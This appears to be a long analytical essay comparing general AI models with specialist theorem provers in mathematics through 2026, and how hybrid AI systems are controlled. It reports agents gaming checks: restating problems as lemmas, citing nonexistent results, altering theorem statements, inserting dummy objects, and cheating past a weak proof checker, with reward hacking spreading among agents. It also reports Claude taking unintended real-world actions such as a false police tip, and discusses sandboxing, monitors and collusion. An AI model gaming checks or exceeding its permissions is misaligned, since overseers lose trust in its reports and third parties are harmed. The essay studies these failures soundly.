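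The general model and the specialist therefore had nearly opposite roles in AlphaProof and the Erdős results. In July 2024, a general model prepared the problems and the specialist found the proofs. Eighteen months later, a general model found the main argument and the specialist turned it into a machine-checkable proof. The problems were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress on a fixed task, but the credit moved in the direction Shah expected.

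## Can general models now do without specialist provers?

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the argument for Erdős Problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. If a general model can do both jobs, a system no longer needs a trained prover, although it may still need Lean to check the result. Later in 2026, several studies compared general models with trained provers on the same problems. The general models did better in most of these comparisons, but few of the studies changed only the prover.

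### The 2025 olympiad

In 2025, a general model outscored the previous year's specialist provers at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The provers, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had scored 28 of 42 points. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general model, solved five of the six problems and scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students.

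Google DeepMind prepared this version of Deep Think for olympiad mathematics by training it further on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, giving it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and adding general advice about olympiad problems to its instructions. Deep Think was therefore partly a specialist, though one adapted from a general model, as Barnett expected. The two contests also set different problems, so the seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress. Still, Deep Think did not need a trained prover. It also did not use Lean, so people had to read every proof.

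### Four agents and nine Erdős problems

Google DeepMind later compared general models with AlphaProof on open research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents that write Lean proofs. Each agent starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and has "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are missing.

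The team built four agents, all of which use Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- The basic agent edits the file, compiles it in Lean, reads any error messages and edits again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, it notes in the file what it has learned and starts a new session from there. Several copies work separately until one of them finds a proof.
- The agent with AlphaProof can also send gaps to the prover, which returns a proof, a disproof or a message that it failed.
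- The agent with evolutionary search has no AlphaProof, but its copies share their unfinished proofs. Lean can't tell how promising an unfinished proof is, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The copies mostly build on the highest-ranked ones.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the evolutionary search.

Erdős Problem 125 is the study's example of how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. One set contains the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and another contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large N. They do not, because the sums leave a large gap wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest number below 243 in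 the first set is 121, and the largest below 256 in the second is 85, so no sum lies between 121 + 85 = 206 and 243.

Gemini guessed the answer and wrote a proof outline with four gaps. AlphaProof filled three in ten minutes but failed on the main one. Gemini then split that gap into three smaller steps, including finding powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together, and AlphaProof proved all three in under three minutes.

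The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. The team then gave those nine to the other agents, and the basic agent solved all of them. AlphaProof by itself solved none, with about 64 hours on Google's AI chips for each problem. Weaker general models also failed, with or without AlphaProof:

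| General model | Solved without AlphaProof (of 9) | Solved with AlphaProof (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 (full agent) |

If we count only solved problems, the Shapley value assigns all nine to Gemini 3.1 Pro and none to AlphaProof. This probably underrates AlphaProof, which ran only in its lower-compute search mode, without the extra training of Test-Time RL.

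The choice of problems, on the other hand, was unfair to the basic agent. The team compared the agents only on the nine problems that the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent could match the full agent but not beat it. The team did not run the basic agent on the other 344, some of which it might have solved. The basic agent also had 100 attempts at each of the nine. Someone who did not know which problems were within reach would have had to pay for attempts at all 353.

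### What AlphaProof saved

AlphaProof looks more useful when cost is considered. For six of the nine problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues plot the share of successful runs against the average cost of a proof. Adding AlphaProof made little difference to the basic agent on four of the six, but made the agent more efficient on the other two, Problem 125 and one part of Problem 12.

The full agent cut the cost of a proof by a factor of two to five on Problems 125 and 138. On the other four problems, it was about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents. These figures exclude the cost of running AlphaProof, about $60 per problem, but the team reports that including it would not change the results beyond the margin of error.

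The saving on Problem 138 is weak evidence that AlphaProof helps. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made no clear difference on that problem, so the saving probably came from the evolutionary search, which needs only general models, or from combining that search with AlphaProof. Costs also varied widely from run to run, and the full agent had only ten runs per problem. The trained prover's clearest benefit in this study was cheaper proofs on two of six problems.

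The team had chosen the full agent for the large search because simpler loops did poorly on competition problems at the time. Tsoukalas and colleagues call the basic agent's success surprising and credit it to better language models and Lean's feedback. They think the full agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve. This view, from the company that built AlphaProof, is close to Shah's forecast.

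### The same conjectures with simpler tools

A larger comparison uses the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians record sequences of whole numbers and conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini select and formalize 492 of these conjectures, and their full agent proved 44. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *OEIS Open* gave the same 492 to general models in a simple loop, with up to $50 to spend on each conjecture. The models had a command line, a text editor and a report on their remaining time and money, but no AlphaProof or evolutionary search.

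| System | Conjectures resolved (%) | Average cost per resolved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | 9 | about $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | $10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 was tested on a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a limit of $200, and resolved 44.

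The costs in the table seem to cover only successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures. If each failure used the full $50, the total cost was about $127 per resolved conjecture. The estimate for AlphaProof Nexus, which its developers gave to Epoch AI privately, also appears to leave out failures. So we can't tell from the similar averages which system would be cheaper for someone who doesn't know in advance which conjectures each can solve.

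### Newer models, more tools and less review

*OEIS Open* compares systems that differ in much more than the prover. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, three months before Claude Opus 4.8 came out. Epoch AI didn't run Gemini 3.1 Pro in its own harness or give Claude access to AlphaProof, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the system around it.

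Claude also had tools that AlphaProof Nexus lacked, including Python and SageMath, a large mathematical software package. These matter because a model can resolve a conjecture by finding a counterexample, and even the smallest one it can find may be enormous. One of the conjectures, from 2013, concerns the remainders left when we divide the numbers 2ᵏ − k by n. For n = 3, the first four numbers are 1, 2, 5 and 12, which leave remainders 1, 2, 2 and 0, so four numbers are enough to produce every possible remainder. According to the conjecture, this always takes fewer than 2(p − 1) numbers, where p is the nth prime. For n = 3, the third prime is 5, so the limit is 8.

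A model disproved this with n = 550,172, where the first 17 million numbers still miss one remainder. Nobody could find such a counterexample by reasoning in words. The system that beat AlphaProof Nexus was therefore still a hybrid, with no trained prover but with specialist mathematical software as well as Lean.

The 44 conjectures proved by AlphaProof Nexus also had more human review than Claude's 147. People confirmed that the 44 meant the same in Lean as in English. Epoch AI did not check this for the 147, so Claude may have proved mistranslated, easier versions of some conjectures. A second checking program, which Epoch AI plans to use in future, gave a total of 144. Claude's total would fall to 44 only if more than 100 of its proofs were invalid, which seems very unlikely for conjectures about simple operations on whole numbers.

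The most plausible explanation is that using a better general model with ordinary programming tools helped more than AlphaProof and the evolutionary search had. This supports Shah's forecast, but it does not show that AlphaProof would add nothing to Claude. Epoch AI could test that by giving Claude access to AlphaProof as another tool.

### Formalizing whole papers

A trained prover might still be the better choice for formalizing a proof that someone else has found, as Aristotle did in January. *LeanMarathon* tested this with two research papers about Erdős problems, which both had proofs in English. All its agents run on GPT-5.5. One drafts a Lean outline of the paper with placeholders for the proofs, and another checks that its main theorems match the paper's. Others each prove a single lemma, and another repairs the outline when a lemma turns out to be false or badly stated.

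The system proved all seven target theorems and about 250 lemmas for about $1,070 in model fees. Given the same inputs, Aristotle worked for 40 hours on one paper and left the two deepest steps unproved. It worked for 24 hours on one theorem from the other paper and produced a 24-line file that stated the theorem without proving it.

GPT-5.5 also failed when its harness was worse. An earlier version of *LeanMarathon* spent about twelve days on one of the two papers and proved none of its main theorems. The agent that repaired the outline could not see the original paper, so it invented mathematics that was not in it. The agents that proved lemmas were also allowed to give up if a proof looked too long, and they often did. The developers changed these two rules and started again on the same paper, so they had adjusted their harness to one of the two test papers, while Aristotle had no such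 help.

The gap is narrower on smaller tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested systems on proving in Lean that short programs meet their specifications. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, was given some written guidance about Lean and a tool for working with it, and proved 31 of 32 in one set and 136 of 183 in another. Aristotle proved 28 in the first set and 132 in the second. Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds better search and other aids to Claude Code, proved all 32 in the first and 159 in the second.

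General models have since formalized much bigger results. Jiang and colleagues describe an eleven-day project in which Claude agents, with occasional direction from people, formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem by constructing a fluid flow whose velocity becomes infinite in finite time. The general model GPT-6 Astra then formalized and checked the proof in 17 hours. Eight months earlier, the much shorter proof for Problem 728 was given to the specialist prover Aristotle to formalize.

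### Why people still train provers

Some of the strongest results of 2025 depended on trained provers. Jiang and colleagues compiled scores on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. In July 2025 a system that used the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 95.9 per cent, while Seed-Prover, a trained prover, solved all but one. In September a system that combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with a trained prover reached 99.2 per cent. These systems had very different budgets, and with all three above 95 per cent, the test leaves little room to tell them apart.

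By 2026 the strongest systems for research mathematics, both formal and informal, were typically harnesses around frontier general models, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Research groups still trained specialist provers, mainly to make them smaller and cheaper. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) presents one with 4 billion parameters that solved 86.1 per cent of the miniF2F benchmark with up to 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover with 671 billion parameters, had solved 82.4 per cent with the same number of attempts.

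Trained provers also seem to keep an advantage at writing a complete Lean proof without help. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solved 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. In *ProofEvolve*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of them unaided, but solved most of them inside a search that used Lean's feedback. The comparison is loose because the numbers of attempts may differ, but it suggests that general models catch up by correcting their mistakes, which takes more computation than getting a proof right in one go.

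The best evidence for trained provers comes from October 2026. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, trained an open-weight language model to formalize theorems along with their proofs, while an automated search improved its harness. They tested it on 771 theorems whose proofs had no public Lean version. A system succeeded if at least one of its four attempts correctly captured what the theorem meant. AIProver alone succeeded on 36.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for Aristotle and 41.9 per cent for Claude Code. It was much more useful as a helper for Claude Code and for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent:

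| Helper | Claude Code (%) | Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 34.1 |
| OpenGauss | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5 | 44.5 |
| AIProver | 79.8 | 62.4 |

Numina-Lean-Agent is a useful control because it adds Lean tools to a coding agent without a trained prover. It produced about four-fifths of AIProver's gain with Claude Code (30.6 of 37.9 points), but only a little over a third with Codex (10.4 of 28.3). Training the prover accounts for at most the remaining gain, and some of that may come from AIProver's specially designed harness. Jana and colleagues also trained AIProver on material from some of the same sources as the test, which may have given it an advantage.

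An attempt with Claude Code also cost less with AIProver ($1.55) than with Numina-Lean-Agent ($2.03). Cost can prevent people without large budgets from formalizing a result at all. Jana and colleagues point out that the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took six billion output tokens, far more than most academic groups could afford.

These results fit Drexler's expectation that specialists remain useful alongside a general model, although they cover only formalization and come from AIProver's developers. They fit Barnett's account equally well, because AIProver started as a language model that others had trained, and much of its appeal is that it costs less to run.

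Specialist provers' cost advantage may not last. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes an interface that lets a general model edit a proof's logical structure directly, without knowing the proof language's exact notation. This substantially lowered the fees for general models without any extra training. *LAMP* (2026) notes that trained provers become less effective in unfamiliar areas of mathematics, and that the largest ones take a lot of computing power to run.

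### Every formal agent keeps the checker

General models have taken over much of the work of finding proofs from specialist provers, but Lean still does the checking. The basic agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in *OEIS Open* and the agents in *LeanMarathon* all depended on it. A trained prover does the same job as a general model, so it adds less as the model improves. Lean's kernel checks proofs rather than finding them, so a more productive model leaves it with more to check.

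Better models still make mistakes that are easy to miss in English. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the most promising failures of their full agent and found that Gemini often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when told not to. On several problems, it relied on "established" results that did not exist. Either kind of proof might look finished on paper, but in Lean the missing step still contains "sorry", the placeholder for an unfinished proof.

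The checker's verdict is reliable only if the checker is independent of the model. An agent with access to a command line could alter the theorem, tamper with Lean's library or add an assumption that makes the proof trivial. *OEIS Open* therefore used three separate computing environments, none connected to the internet. The model worked in the first and could send out only the text of its proof. A clean copy of Lean compiled that text in the second. A program called SafeVerify ran in the third, where it compared the theorem with Epoch AI's own copy, looked for extra assumptions and ran every step through the kernel again.

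Without a checker, people have to check the answers. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems whose solutions they have not published. The project released its third round of results in October 2026. According to Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed the graders' threshold on seven of ten research-level problems for a total of $36. But the organizers needed thirty experts to review the answers from the five systems in the test.

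OpenAI's release of 6 October was far too large for that kind of review. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because they shared a sign error. A complete Lean proof of their theorems could not have depended on that error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

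Proof code does not always cover everything in a paper. For example, Jiang and colleagues describe a family of results about the volumes of convex shapes for which the Lean code covers certain geometric bounds and when they are exact, but not the related inequalities about functions. Readers of the release need to know which theorems Lean checked, as well as whether a paper comes with code.

One famous result shows more clearly what the checker contributes. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The statement compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a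 few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

No experiment could establish this, because it is a claim about every possible method of calculation. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting either company or following every step. They still have to check that the Lean statement defines the permanent and the allowed calculations correctly, but those definitions are much shorter than the proofs.

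Checking the statement can be harder than it sounds. *LeanMarathon* also tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, which relies on number theory missing from Lean's library. The agents replaced the missing theory with a dummy object and filled in the key step with made-up values. The resulting file compiled and passed all automated checks without proving anything about the conjecture.

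Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had similar trouble in a project on quantum computing. General coding agents wrote all 126,367 lines of its Lean code in 63 days and exposed several errors in the published proof. In late April, 114 of the 283 target statements were still incomplete, although only one explicit gap (marked "sorry" in Lean) remained. This was because agents had assumed things they were supposed to prove or had changed the statements themselves. One lemma required an object close to a given measurement, and an agent had supplied an unrelated object that satisfied the Lean version. When the agents restored the correct statements, the number of gaps rose to ten before it fell to zero. One of the original paper's authors then compared the final theorem with the published one, and worked with the team to trace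 its definitions back to Lean's most basic terms.

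## Does a hybrid act as one agent or as a set of services?

Two hybrids can use the same model and tools and still work very differently, depending on who or what decides which part runs next. Readers can learn little about that decision from scores and costs. The decision matters to the dispute between Drexler and his critics because Drexler expected people to connect bounded services and keep the important choices for themselves, while Ngo expected a single overseer to direct the work. It also affects whether people can follow what a system is doing and stop it.

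### Who decides what happens next?

Jiang and colleagues note that in systems for formal mathematics, control may come from what a model has learned or from the code around it. Three arrangements are common. In a fixed pipeline, developers set the order of the steps in advance. In a routed system, a router sends each request to one of several services. In a model-directed system, a general model uses each result to choose the next step.

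| Control structure | Who sets the subgoals | What can stop the process | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The developers, in advance | The code, after the last step or a failed check; the operator | Every handover, in a format the developers chose |
| Router | The user sets the task, and the chosen service handles its own steps | The router, by not passing a request on; the operator | The request, the choice of service and the reply |
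| Model-directed | The model, as it works | The model, by making no more calls; the harness, at a limit; the operator | Each call and its result, but not always the reasons |

A pipeline is the easiest of the three to inspect. In LLM+P, for example, someone can check the translated planning problem for mistakes before the planner runs. But a pipeline cannot change its steps to suit the request. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes the usual way of answering questions from a company's files. The system looks for documents that match the question, and a language model then writes the answer. Google's alternative adds an orchestrator, which judges whether a request needs several steps and delegates them, and a planner, which works out where to look. This raised accuracy on tests of factual questions by up to 34 per cent,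 so giving models more control over the steps can improve results.

GPT-5 worked as a router when it chose among four chess tools. The record of such a system shows which tool the model chose but not why. Drexler's scheme, which matches requests to services by comparing vectors, would be easier to audit because anyone could recalculate the similarity scores.

AlphaProof Nexus is model-directed, since Gemini chooses when to call the prover. Its subgoals don't exist until the model writes them, so nobody can approve them in advance. People can still intervene in a model-directed system. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI co-mathematician* describes how, in Google's system of that name, a coordinating agent first refines the research question with the user, who can interrupt at any time. The agents also ask for help when they get stuck. But an interruption helps only if somebody notices the problem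 in time, whereas a pipeline's fixed order limits the system even when nobody is watching.

### Do the safety properties of services carry over?

Drexler expected services to be easier to control than a general agent because each service has a bounded task and limited resources, people can read what the services exchange, and developers can test or replace one service without changing the rest. A chess engine or a SAT solver has all four properties. If a general model directs the tools, the system as a whole keeps only the resource limits in full. Its exchanges are still partly readable, but only the tools have bounded tasks and can be tested or replaced separately.

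A bounded task limits a tool because the tool can't do anything else. Lc0, for example, only evaluates chess positions, however badly a model uses it. For a general model, the task is only an instruction, and the model may pursue it in ways that nobody intended, so it can use even a narrow tool, such as a web form, unsafely. In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, Claude submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and gave police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

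Limits on resources can hold for the whole system if something outside the model enforces them. Anthropic responded to these incidents by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes much stricter limits on a team of 1,000 Claude agents that produced a new formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual machine without internet access, which could connect only to a gateway to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Within these limits, the agents were free to choose their own methods.

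Most hybrids pass text or code between their parts, so people can read the exchanges. Exceptions include the chess systems whose language models receive vectors from inside an engine. Even a readable call doesn't reveal why the model made it. On ARC-AGI-3, the best-scoring harness preserves the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read.

A rule that makes exchanges easier to check can have side effects when a general model has to follow it. The Rethlas harness requires its agent to quote in full every published result it cites. Liu reports that, on the algebraic groups problem mentioned earlier, this would have meant reproducing copyrighted text from a book, so the agent did not cite the book. The rule therefore made the record of the proof's sources less complete.

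The amount of text is also a problem. The 1,000 Claude agents produced roughly two billion tokens, or perhaps 1.5 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about eleven years to read them. Anthropic relied on the classifier and on an offline monitor that reviewed every action. People can't read most of the exchanges in a system of that size, so they depend on software to pick out what they should see.

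Tools are fairly easy to replace. A developer could replace Lc0 with Stockfish and change little except the interface. Replacing the general model may take no more work, but it changes how the system sets subgoals, chooses tools and interprets their results. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, stopped solving Erdős problems when it ran on a weaker Gemini model. A new general model is also harder to test than a new solver, which developers can check against a specification, because they can't write a complete specification for a model that must handle whatever problems arise.

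### What counts as one system?

Whether a hybrid as a whole has a property depends on what counts as part of it, and definitions of an agent differ on this. Liu's definition includes an agent's tools, so a model that calls Lean and Lean itself count as one agent.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single unified system has to pass a type of Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college admissions exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. "Unified" means that the system is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. The stated purpose of this requirement is to exclude a set of subsystems each specialized in one of the tests.

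The clause can be applied to hybrids not designed for those tests. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they clearly fail the clause. They divided the problems by subject, and neither could discuss the other's work or explain its own in conversation. The language model that uses Lc0 to explain a knight blunder comes much closer to passing because it handles the whole conversation, although it has to work out the reasons for a move from the engine's lines.

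The clause is harder to apply if we give that language model a specialist program for playing Montezuma's Revenge. The model could describe the game during play, so the system would meet the requirement to report its progress. But a subsystem built for one test would be playing the game, which the clause is supposed to rule out. The clause works well for assemblies with no general model, but it leads to conflicting answers when a general model can talk about work that a specialist subsystem did.

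Philosophers have debated a similar boundary for people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. We would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. They argue that we should then count the computer's work too, because the only difference is that it happens outside the skull.

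Clark and Chalmers' best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

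Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that Otto can lose his notebook by pointing out that the brain also loses abilities temporarily, in sleep or intoxication. They require only that a tool be generally available when needed. By this standard, a model and a code interpreter it always has could count as one thinker, while a model and a chess engine connected for a single experiment probably could not. They also suggest that a brain develops in ways that complement the tools around it. Claude's training on particular tool formats is similar.

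In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that being coupled to a thinker doesn't make an object part of the thinker. They joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 when a mathematician is using it. They think that what goes on inside the object also matters, and nothing inside a pencil resembles thought. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either, yet neurons are parts of something that does.

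Clark answers the joke but doesn't say which coupled objects are parts. Adams and Aizawa's point seems strong for widely shared tools. Thousands of unrelated programs call Z3, and it would be strange to count the solver as part of each one.

Most of the safety questions don't depend on who is right. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, his doctor can still read it, and Otto can still copy it into a new one. Likewise, if a chess engine is part of an agent, people can still inspect its output and replace the engine. A hybrid can therefore be a single agent while some of its parts have the properties Drexler wanted from services.

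### A team of copies proves a conjecture

It is harder to distinguish one agent from a set of services when the parts are copies of one general model. In the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, Barnett could answer that its copies did not coordinate. By late 2026, teams of copies of one model were doing some of the most difficult work in mathematics.

On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two papers by a team of AI agents working with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the main paper presents a proof of one case of a conjecture about class groups. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, so 6 factors only as 2 × 3. If we also allow numbers such as 1 + √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A class group is a finite set, with a rule for adding its elements, that measures how badly unique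 factorization fails in such a number system.

For an odd prime p, count the elements x for which adding p copies of x gives zero. The count is always at least 1, because zero qualifies. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average count is exactly 2 across all imaginary quadratic fields, which are the number systems built from the square root of a negative number. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for p = 3 in 1971. The new paper gives a proof for p = 5.

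The system that found the proof, Cogentic, runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A scheduler divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate provers pursue them in parallel.
2. One group of reviewers looks for errors in each draft. Another compares the drafts from the same round to find blind spots that they share. Both groups assume that every step is wrong and every citation is invented until someone proves otherwise.
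3. If the reviewers reject a draft, the system still saves any lemma that passes a second check. It records these lemmas, along with the dead ends, in a ledger that later rounds can use.

The scheduler and an adviser that reviews the logs may only allocate work and look for gaps, without guessing the answer to the mathematical problem or favouring an approach.

Cogentic first proved that the average grows no faster than a power of a logarithm, and then that it stays below a fixed limit. After the research team pushed for the exact value, Cogentic showed that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is 2. One of its main ideas was to replace the condition that five copies of x add up to zero with two relations that are easier to count with, y = 2x and 2y = −x. The second relation holds because 5x = 0 gives 2y = 4x = −x. Google DeepMind reports that a Lean pipeline within Cogentic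 then formalized the main theorems of both papers, and that Lean accepted them.

Pagano understood the main idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then turned it into a general method for every odd prime and gave the method to the agents. He was unusually well placed to do this because he wrote his doctorate under Lenstra (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*). Cogentic used the method to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the results in the other paper. Aletheia 2, another Google DeepMind system, used it to improve a bound for p = 7. Liu describes a similar case in which an agent solved exactly the problem it was given, and people had to extract the general method and notice that it applied to a second conjecture.

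### Is the team a set of services?

Cogentic is organized much as Drexler described. Its agents have separate roles and a limited job in each round, and they exchange drafts and lemmas that people can read. The scheduler is a bounded service that coordinates other services. It is not allowed to give mathematical opinions, which makes it almost the opposite of Ngo's overseer, who needs a broad understanding of the work. A person also chose the problem and decided where to apply the method next.

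Cogentic's provers and reviewers get their roles from the prompts and the harness, not from differences in ability, so a prover could become a reviewer with new instructions. Drexler expected specialists because different fields require different knowledge, but Cogentic doesn't separate its provers from its reviewers for that reason. Aletheia, the forerunner of Aletheia 2, also divided roles without relying on differences in ability. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) used Aletheia to produce several research papers. According to InfoQ (2026), it combined a generator that proposed steps, a verifier that looked for flaws and a reviser that corrected them, all based on Gemini 3 Deep Think.

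Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Cogentic's designers apparently expected this, because they assigned a group of reviewers to look for shared blind spots, but those reviewers also run on Gemini 4. Drexler argued in 2019 that people can prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems differ in abilities, knowledge and roles, compete to propose and criticize solutions, and keep no memory of earlier rounds. Cogentic's agents differ in roles, but they share weights, and the ledger gives them a common memory. Lean provides a check that does not depend on Gemini's judgement, but most work outside mathematics has no equivalent.

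If shared weights made a team one agent, we would expect its members to behave alike. Google DeepMind tested 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71 conjectures in Lean. Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the agents had the same weights and core instructions but different scientific personas, and communicated through a forum, private messages and a shared library. Their instructions required genuine proofs. After the team had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a way to get invalid proofs past the weak checking program.

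*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a method of cheating spread among the agents within 27 minutes. 14 per cent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. A team in which some members report others is hard to describe as one agent, even though they all have the same weights.

Agents that behave well separately can fail together, so testing each one alone, as Drexler proposed for services, would miss the danger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 12 networks of 256 agents, in which the researchers planted a cheat on a programming task. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those with none. In a related test with teams of 256, 2 of the 159 agents that saw no earlier work cheated. On a second problem, however,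 all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

A team of copies fits each description only partly. Cogentic is organized as a set of services, but its competence comes mostly from one general model, and its members probably share more weaknesses than separate specialists would. Because the members share weights, someone assessing the system's safety has reason to treat the reviewers as less independent than their roles suggest. Given the experiments on cheating, the assessor also has reason not to assume that the whole team has a single aim.

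People designed Cogentic's roles, but general models can also divide the work themselves. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents one goal, to defeat the dragon at the end of Minecraft, and assigned no roles. For example, one agent came to handle most of the supplies, while another built the portal to the next part of the game. The agents won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Researchers could pause or stop the run at any time but never needed to.

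The work on Fermat's Last Theorem supports the same conclusion. The eleven-day project described earlier needed direction from a researcher and a platform built for formalizing mathematics. Martin's team of 1,000 had only general tools, a list of 60 statements to prove and a division into one lead and 999 helpers. It used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This fits Ngo's prediction that structures specified by people would become uncompetitive, but the later team also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier one had proved, which may explain some of the difference.
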